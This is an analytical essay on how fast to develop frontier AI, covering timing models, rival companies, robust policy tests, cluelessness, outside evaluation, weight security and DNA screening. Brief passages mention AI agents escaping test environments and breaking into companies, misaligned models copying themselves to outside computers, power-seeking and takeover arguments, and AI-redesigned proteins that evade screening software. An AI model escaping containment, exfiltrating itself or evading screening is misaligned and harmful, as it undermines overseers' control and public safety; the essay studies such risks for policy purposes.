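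Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before developers can build such a system from a possible pause before they deploy it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, when researchers can examine it, and quite fast for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years. Tests make the pause more useful if decision-makers are willing to deploy sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

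Amodei similarly argues that 2023 was too early, because researchers learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. But he wants to slow development before the final system arrives, whereas some of Bostrom's scenarios favour speeding it up. Speeding up is a bad idea if a half-controlled system can already escape or improve itself, because there may then be no safe point to pause.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, counts Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic expected people to quote the paper's calculation in support of acceleration, although it leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but thought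 it worth investigating as one part of a more complex view. His result also obscures a conflict among people now alive, since the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, who can wait longer.

### Jones's model of growth and risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones treats the benefit of AI mainly as economic gain. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. Society chooses how long to use AI, and when it stops using it, the risk ends and people keep the higher level of consumption.

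As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they lose more by dying. Jones estimates that people today value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. The best time to stop AI development is when this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10 / 1 = 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

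| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Two views about the value of money, both common among economists, therefore lead to policies that differ by more than 35 years. With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction, because there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve people's lives. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the stopping ratio falls to 5. Today's ratio is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either view.

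Jones also considers AI that makes people live longer. This greatly raises the tolerable risk, because extra years of life do not lose their value as extra dollars do, and it explains much of the gap between his cautious results and Bostrom's 97 per cent. Someone who expects AI mainly to make goods cheaper should accept little risk, but could accept a lot if they expected it to end ageing.

In the basic model, the yearly risk never falls and a single planner makes the decision. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of waiting for better safety methods and the presence of rivals, both of which matter for pacing.

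### Rivals

Axios compared the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. In that situation, promises to slow down mean little without penalties for breaking them, and neither the accord nor OpenAI's proposal includes any.

The comparison may be too pessimistic. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the staff letter and wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down "to survive". A company that believes this does not want to race if the others hold back, since winning would not protect it from a catastrophe. It mainly needs to know that the others are holding back. Inspection could then achieve a lot even without heavy fines, though it would not restrain a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated.

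Foreign developers are harder to inspect. Leading open models, many of them Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking in 2026, according to Britain's AI Security Institute. A six-week delay fits within that lead, but a year-long one would not unless Chinese companies also slowed down. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. As a first step, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which could help in an emergency but does not limit what either country builds.

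### Concentrated power

A few companies that jointly decide how fast to improve their products look much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A limit on the best models would let smaller companies catch up, which would spread power, but expensive audits could keep new companies out.

If a limit applies only to models on sale, a company can keep a stronger one for its own staff and gain an advantage that nobody outside can see. Anthropic has restricted the internal use of one frontier model until it has done more tests. A limit on training would cover internal models from the start. Somebody must also set the limit. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but they do not explain how it would do so.

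### Self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he writes but objects that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic. The company was ahead in the race and already did much of the testing it wanted the law to require of others. Amodei was also not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent without a government behind them, and would prefer regulators to enforce rules the industry had not designed.

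The leaked bill strengthened this criticism a month later. The training delay is some evidence against it, because the delay holds back Anthropic's next product and does not bind its rivals. Postponing its share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions" could also be costly for OpenAI. A self-interested proposal can still be right, but self-interest is a reason to judge a rule by its effect on its sponsor, and a binding 60-day wait would set Anthropic back more than the 14 days it has chosen.

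### Harms that continue during a slowdown

The objection in the "Stochastic Parrots" statement on the pause letter also applies to pacing in 2026, since the models behind today's abuse images and biased rejections are already in use. Anthropic's transfer of staff to monitoring and safeguards may protect some users of its current products, but security for model weights and alignment research mostly address future risks.

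A slowdown could help people at risk now if legislators and companies used the time to deal with the risks of existing products. It could also make things worse for them if politicians treated it as proof that they had dealt with AI. The delay itself would harm patients waiting for a treatment, even if the time were used well.

### Are the two mistakes equally bad?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has responded to worries about excessive caution by arguing that over-regulation does far less harm than under-regulation. The calculation above supports this when the risk is extinction. If each year of needless delay cost 18 million lives, the delay would have to last more than 450 years to cause as many deaths as the loss of everyone now alive. Unlike extinction, over-regulation is also reversible, because a government can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary.

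Her reply compares how bad the two mistakes would be but leaves out how likely each one is. If a year's delay lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it causes 18 million deaths and prevents 820,000 on average, even though extinction would be far worse than the delay. Governments can also be slow to repeal rules that protect established companies, and regulation that drives research to less careful developers would not be cautious. The argument is most convincing for short delays that end unless officials renew them, and during which somebody does safety work that outsiders can check.

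## Whether any action is good on every view of the future

Arguments about slowing AI down depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. A decision-maker could avoid these arguments by choosing measures that are robustly good, meaning better than doing nothing under every seriously held view of which risks are real and how likely they are. Someone who worries only about scams and biased hiring could support the same measure as someone who expects AI to escape human control. Incident reporting comes close to this standard, but a measure that meets it can still do far too little.

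### Four tests for decisions without agreed probabilities

Suppose a government can do nothing, require developers to report incidents, or license frontier models, so that no company may release one without official approval. The government doesn't know whether AI will cause only near harms or could also cause a catastrophe. The invented numbers in the table give the net value of each choice compared with doing nothing.

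| Choice | Near harms only | Catastrophe possible |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | +1 | +1 |
| Licensing | −2 | +6 |

The first test is whether one choice dominates another, meaning that it is better in every scenario. Reporting dominates doing nothing, so anyone who accepts the table should prefer reporting, however likely they think each scenario is. Neither reporting nor licensing dominates the other.

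A less strict test asks whether one choice is better on average under every credible set of probabilities. If p is the probability that a catastrophe is possible, the expected value of licensing is

6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2

Reporting is always worth 1, so licensing is better when p exceeds 3/8. The value of p is higher than the probability of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe that is possible may never happen. If credible estimates of p range from 0.1 to 0.6, neither option is better across the whole range, so this test doesn't settle the choice. If they range from 0.4 to 0.7, licensing is better throughout, so it passes the test.

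The third test needs no probabilities. It selects the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for the scenario that proves true.

| Choice | Regret if near harms only | Regret if catastrophe possible | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Licensing | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Licensing wins here, but adding an option that the government would never choose can switch its decision to reporting. Suppose an adviser adds a subsidy for rapid releases, worth +5 if there are only near harms and −20 if a catastrophe is possible. The worst-case regret of licensing rises to 7, while that of reporting stays at 5, so reporting now wins.

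The last test favours choices that keep options open, such as a rule that a legislature can repeal. Engineers can apply the same idea to a single system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that, where consequences may be hard to reverse, operators remain able to take over from an AI system, reduce its functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down.

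### Why a robust measure can be too weak

A government can also combine reporting with licensing. If their effects simply add up, the combination is worth −1 when there are only near harms and +7 when a catastrophe is possible, an average of 8p − 1. Reporting alone is worth 1, so the combination is better when p exceeds 1/4. At p = 0.6, it is worth 3.8. So even if reporting is an easy decision, the government may still face a hard one about whether to do more.

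It could begin with reporting and add licensing only if the reports reveal a serious danger. Suppose the reports show within a year whether the danger is serious, and that licensing introduced then is worth +3 instead of +6. The plan's average value is 1 + 3p, which is higher than the value of introducing both reporting and licensing immediately if p is below 0.4. If there is only an even chance that the government acts on the warning, p must be below about 0.31 for the plan to be better.

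In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Examples include technical expertise in government, the ability to test models, and forums for international coordination. They class strict near-term safety requirements as a bet on early arrival, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs as a bet on late arrival. Governments may well fail to act. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, the researchers point out, but no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically.

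Sarma and colleagues take seriously the objection that caution does hidden harm. Nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued because of a premature rule, whereas a disaster that follows a failure to prepare is easy to see. They also concede that much of the preparation would not be finished in time if AI advanced as fast as the shortest credible forecasts suggest. A policy that works whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 may still fail if it arrives in 2027.

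In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly supported policies that preserved options, prepared for a fast reaction or gave the world better information. His examples were transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He wrote that these policies were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible".

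He started with transparency because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. A detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. Disclosure would provide evidence for a more precise law later. By June 2026 he thought this evidence had arrived, mainly because of what Mythos Preview could do. He also thought that even policymakers' new efforts were at least a year behind the technology. He asked for mandatory outside tests and government power to block unsafe models, comparing this to aircraft regulation.

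This plan starts with reporting and depends on somebody introducing licensing later. Anthropic itself wavered, since the draft bill it circulated in October would have let the government block a model only if the danger was imminent. Transparency also burdened AI companies less than other forms of regulation, which may help explain why so little else seemed possible. Not all of Amodei's examples are good on every view, either. Someone who thinks an agreement with China is the best protection against catastrophe could reasonably worry that export controls make one harder to reach.

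### Which views are serious enough to count

The test of credible probabilities depends on whose estimates count, and AI researchers disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

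Some philosophers think the argument for catastrophe is much weaker than these figures suggest. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps to achieve most goals. Thorstad answers that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, since he also cares about other people and the law. Those who argue for catastrophe have to show that AI systems would care so little about anything else that they would permanently disempower humanity.

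The best-known mathematical version of the argument is based on counting possible goals. According to it, most goals favour keeping options open, and a system that has been shut down has no options left. Thorstad imagines adding a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that a system can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains so many options that, by the same counting method, most systems would choose to enter it. So either engineers could neutralise dangerous systems by teaching them about Dreamland, or counting possible goals is weak evidence of what a trained system will do.

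This is a good objection to the claim that power-seeking is nearly inevitable, but it is weaker against evidence from actual systems. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumours when asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. But a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how an agent will behave. In 2026 agents broke into real companies, though this falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

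Thorstad wants stronger arguments before governments and donors devote so much effort to the risk of catastrophe, though he does not conclude that catastrophe is impossible. He notes that doubts about the far risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. This shows a weakness in the definition of "robustly good", because a measure can be better than doing nothing on every view of the future and still be worse than spending the same money on malaria.

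The range of views should also include that of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because turning a new method into products takes longer than inventing it, and people and organisations take longer still to adopt those products. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. If they are right, drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make matters much worse, so the table gives licensing a −2 under their view.

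AI's scientific progress in 2026 was faster than many expected, but it does not by itself refute a prediction about adoption. The break-ins are a more direct challenge, because developers failed to contain their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security would have prevented the break-ins, as the British AI minister said of that summer's incidents. Their view is still credible enough that a measure counts as robustly good only if it does well in the future they expect.

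### Cluelessness about long-run effects

All four tests assume that someone can fill in the table. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what follows if people cannot predict most of the consequences of their actions. In slides on the same subject, Greaves describes the worry that we may never "have the faintest idea" which of two actions will have better consequences overall.

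Greaves separates two sources of this problem. Suppose you help a stranger across the road and hold up a few drivers. The delay can change when couples conceive, and therefore which children are born. One of their descendants might become a tyrant. But walking past the stranger might also have led to a tyrant, and you have no reason to think either more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. She argues, against the philosopher James Lenman, that it is reasonable to treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so that they cancel out and you can help the stranger.

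Complex cluelessness is harder because we have reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Licensing frontier models could lower the risk of catastrophe by stopping a reckless release. It could also raise the risk by moving development to less careful countries or by concentrating power in a few licensed companies. These effects are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume they cancel.

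Even incident reporting could have such effects. If its unpredictable long-run effects could be worth anything from −5 to +5, its total value in each scenario would lie between −4 and +6, and it would no longer dominate doing nothing.

Philosophers have several replies:

- A decision-maker can settle on a best estimate and act on it. This always gives an answer, but two careful people with the same evidence may arrive at opposite ones.
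- Most effects may fade with time, like ripples. That is plausible for a delayed driver but not for human extinction, which would be permanent, so the reply works worst for measures against far risks.
- People can set aside the effects they cannot predict and judge an action by the rest. This suits a doctor treating a patient. It suits licensing less well, because the possible move to careless countries is a specific reason for concern that a government would be ignoring.

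*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply to Greaves, argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. If this is right, even helping the stranger needs a better defence.

Cluelessness about long-run effects is a reason to doubt any claim that a measure is good on every view. It does not justify inaction, since doing nothing also has unpredictable long-run effects. But it is a reason to prefer measures that produce their benefit in a few checkable steps, such as repairing a software flaw, although the repair will also have unforeseen consequences.

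### A funder's search for reliably good goals

Complex cluelessness was a practical problem for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the outcome if achieved. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less hostile by increasing growth, or it might leave too little time for safety work.

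He called this "sign uncertainty" because the effect could be positive or negative, and he used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show why it matters.

| Chance of each result | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 40% |
| 100 units of benefit | 40% | 40% |
| 100 units of harm | 0% | 20% |
| Expected benefit | 40 units | 20 units |

The two grants are equally likely to succeed, but the possible harm halves the value of the second. A foundation that funds projects with a low chance of success can therefore tolerate many failures that achieve nothing, but far fewer that cause harm.

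Muehlhauser contrasted the uncertainty about AI with a successful nuclear policy programme. After the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded work on the danger of stray Soviet weapons, Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for former Soviet states to dismantle them. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. It was hard to find a serious view on which leaving those weapons poorly guarded was better. Muehlhauser used the case to show how much good policy can achieve, but cautioned that he was not suggesting AI's risks were similar.

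With no such obvious goal for AI, Open Philanthropy funded research into which goals would help, scholarships and career advice, training for officials, and work on how to become highly confident that an advanced system is safe. Most of this work is meant to reduce the uncertainty before anyone acts on it. But its own effects are also uncertain, because people trained to work on AI safety may go on to help build stronger systems. One of the grants that Muehlhauser listed as partly for AI governance went to OpenAI in 2017, and people who fear a race between AI companies could reasonably disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

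Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from the think tank Rethink Priorities. For *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Max Räuker and Michael Aird (2023) wrote to 229 people with knowledge of the field in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. They asked how respondents would feel about funding for each of 53 goals. Their public announcement doesn't include levels of agreement for any goal. They put the results in a shared folder, which readers at first had to request access to. They later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept rules on sharing its contents.

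The announcement therefore doesn't show whether any of the 53 goals had nearly everyone's support. One of the survey's creators also pointed out that the survey predates ChatGPT and the political interest that followed, so its results would be a poor guide to opinion in 2026.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports another survey, in which 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society were sent 50 statements about what those companies should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. Ninety-eight per cent of them supported each of several measures, including outside audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming.

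This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Schuett and colleagues chose people who already worked on AI or its governance, and sceptics such as Thorstad might have answered differently. People also agree more easily that a company should hire an auditor than on what the auditor may see or what happens after a bad report. People who disagree about the far risk support all five kinds of measure below, but each has a drawback.

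### Transparency and incident reporting

The same reporting system helps with both near harms and far risks. When a company reports that criminals have used its model for a new kind of fraud, banks can warn their customers within days. When it reports that an agent got out of a test environment, other developers can check their own environments before a more capable agent tries the same thing.

Few countries have a reliable system for reporting incidents. A World Internet Conference study led by Chinese and British researchers examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study may have missed confidential arrangements in some countries, but the result suggests that countries do not automatically adopt even cheap measures with broad support.

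The best-documented drawback is paperwork, particularly where states set different deadlines, as New York and California do. Reports can also expose the company that files them to legal trouble. After seeing California sue OpenAI over 80 incidents, other developers may record fewer of their own, and the public would then lose the early warnings the system is meant to collect. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes, though companies should not be able to use such protection to hide negligence.

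Transparency does harm if it replaces stronger rules. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely within two years could reasonably oppose a federal law that required disclosure and, in exchange, stopped states from doing anything more. SB 53 avoids this problem because it leaves California free to add duties later. The other main worry is that attackers might learn from a detailed report how to exploit a weakness. A confidential channel for such details would largely solve this, but it would reduce public scrutiny.

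### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can check claims that a developer has a reason to slant in its own favour. For example, METR's October 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

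The disagreement about why the risk is low matters more than the agreement that it is low. Safeguards that keep the risk low might still work on next year's model, but if the risk is low because the model is not capable enough to do great damage, that protection weakens with every improvement. Without an outside review, the public would have had only the company's account.

Private access also changed the evaluators' judgement. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, and access can't make up for tests that don't yet exist.

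A dispute at OpenAI that month showed how much evaluators also depend on a company's staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

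The public evidence does not show who is right. If OpenAI is right, companies need clearer rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. If the researchers are right, a company can limit what evaluators learn by punishing the people who talk to them. The researchers also wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could make colleagues more guarded whoever was at fault. In either case, it would help to give evaluators a written right to question staff, and staff a written right to answer. Anthropic's promise of continuing access for embedded evaluators will be more useful if it includes these rights.

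Outside evaluation helps present users only if it tests for the harms they face. METR looks mainly for catastrophic risks. An evaluator with a wider remit could have tested GPT-4o in long conversations about suicide before its launch, and might have found the weakness that OpenAI measured later. Amodei's proposed mandatory tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not that kind of harm.

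The clearest documented drawback of testing is that it can itself put outsiders at risk, as the British institute's test of an Anthropic model did in July 2026. Evaluators also handle secrets that a thief or competitor would value. The strongest objection is that testing may give false reassurance. A company can advertise that METR agreed the risk was low and leave out METR's reasons, and a government may then see no need to act. Publishing evaluators' reasons in full reduces this danger, but more people will usually see a headline than read the reasons.

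### Securing model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it for fraud or hacking straight away. If the model is also dangerous in biology, the theft adds to the far risk. Good security could also help stop a misaligned model from copying itself to outside computers. It makes pacing more useful too, because a company that slows down to do safety work gains little if a less careful group can steal its best model in the meantime.

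Model weights are hard to protect from the most capable attackers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 kinds of attack and described five levels of security. The highest level would stop most operations by the most capable states, but they judged that companies could not yet reach it and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

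Besides costing money, tighter security reduces the number of employees who can work with the weights and slows their work. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks partly to protect the weights better. Security can also obstruct outside evaluators, who need some of the access it restricts.

People who see concentrated power as the main danger have a reason to object to guarding model weights against theft. If one company or government were about to gain overwhelming power from AI, strong security would make it harder for anyone else to catch up. This is a minority view, and theft is an unreliable remedy because the thief may be worse than the owner. Security is easiest to defend for a model that its developer has already decided not to publish, because protecting it better takes nothing away from the public. Using security as an argument against publishing other models would reopen the dispute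 over open weights.

### DNA-synthesis screening

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's design. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks customers who ask for something dangerous. Screening protects against an attacker whether they used an open model, a hosted chatbot or an old textbook, so it does not depend on every AI developer being careful.

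Screening can also reduce a present harm. AI companies block many legitimate biology questions partly because they cannot be sure that anything else will stop an attacker. Reliable screening would give them a reason to loosen those filters, as verified access for biologists already does for some researchers. If the companies don't respond, however, the benefit today is close to zero, while laboratories still wait for some orders. Screening might then narrowly fail the test of dominance but still be worthwhile under almost any credible probability of a biological attack.

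Screening could be worth its cost even if it made an epidemic only slightly less likely. Suppose that suppliers receive ten million orders a year and check 1 per cent of them by hand at $100 each, for a total of $10 million. If an epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage, screening breaks even when it lowers the yearly probability by one in 100,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of delays to research, which could be larger than the cost of the checks.

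An attacker can evade screening by splitting an order between suppliers, using one that does not screen, or buying a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. AI has added another way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and found that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught most of the redesigned sequences, but not all.

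The argument that screening could do harm also rests on these gaps. If one country makes screening compulsory and others do not, dangerous orders may move to suppliers that keep no records, and honest suppliers lose business. This is a reason for countries to seek common rules, but a weak reason to have no screening, because an attacker who must search for a careless supplier has one more chance to make a mistake.

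### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments' central aims to be reducing uncertainty about AI and making society more resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover from it when prevention fails. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| General strength of society | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Groundwork for later defences | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules |
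| Defences that help whatever AI becomes | Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders |
| Measures that suit AI as a normal technology | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one |

The first three groups are useful in both the near and the long term. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer from criminals today and from more capable AI agents later. Whistleblower protection would have been relevant to OpenAI's dismissed researchers, whatever the facts of their case. The main drawback is that these measures take money and staff that other public services could have used, and some of the benefits are hard to measure because they consist of reduced damage from disasters.

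Amodei also suggests approving medicines faster, which could be good on every view of the future. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials. Patients would get effective drugs sooner, which would also reduce the number of lives lost if AI development slowed, and a country that can approve a vaccine quickly is better prepared for an engineered epidemic. But regulators might trust simulations too early and approve drugs that injure people. Setting the standard of proof before companies have products waiting makes that mistake less likely.

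The resilience approach could do harm if people think it is enough and see little reason for stronger measures. A society can recover from a cyberattack or a wave of fraud, but not from extinction. Resilience helps against a far risk only if something survives to recover, or if the defences stop the catastrophe at an earlier stage.

The fourth group is not good on every view of the future, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Competition and open models have benefits today, but they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, because more groups would have the most capable systems and no single authority could stop them. A government that promoted open models and later changed its mind about the danger could create a licensing system within a few years, but it could not recall weights that had already been released.
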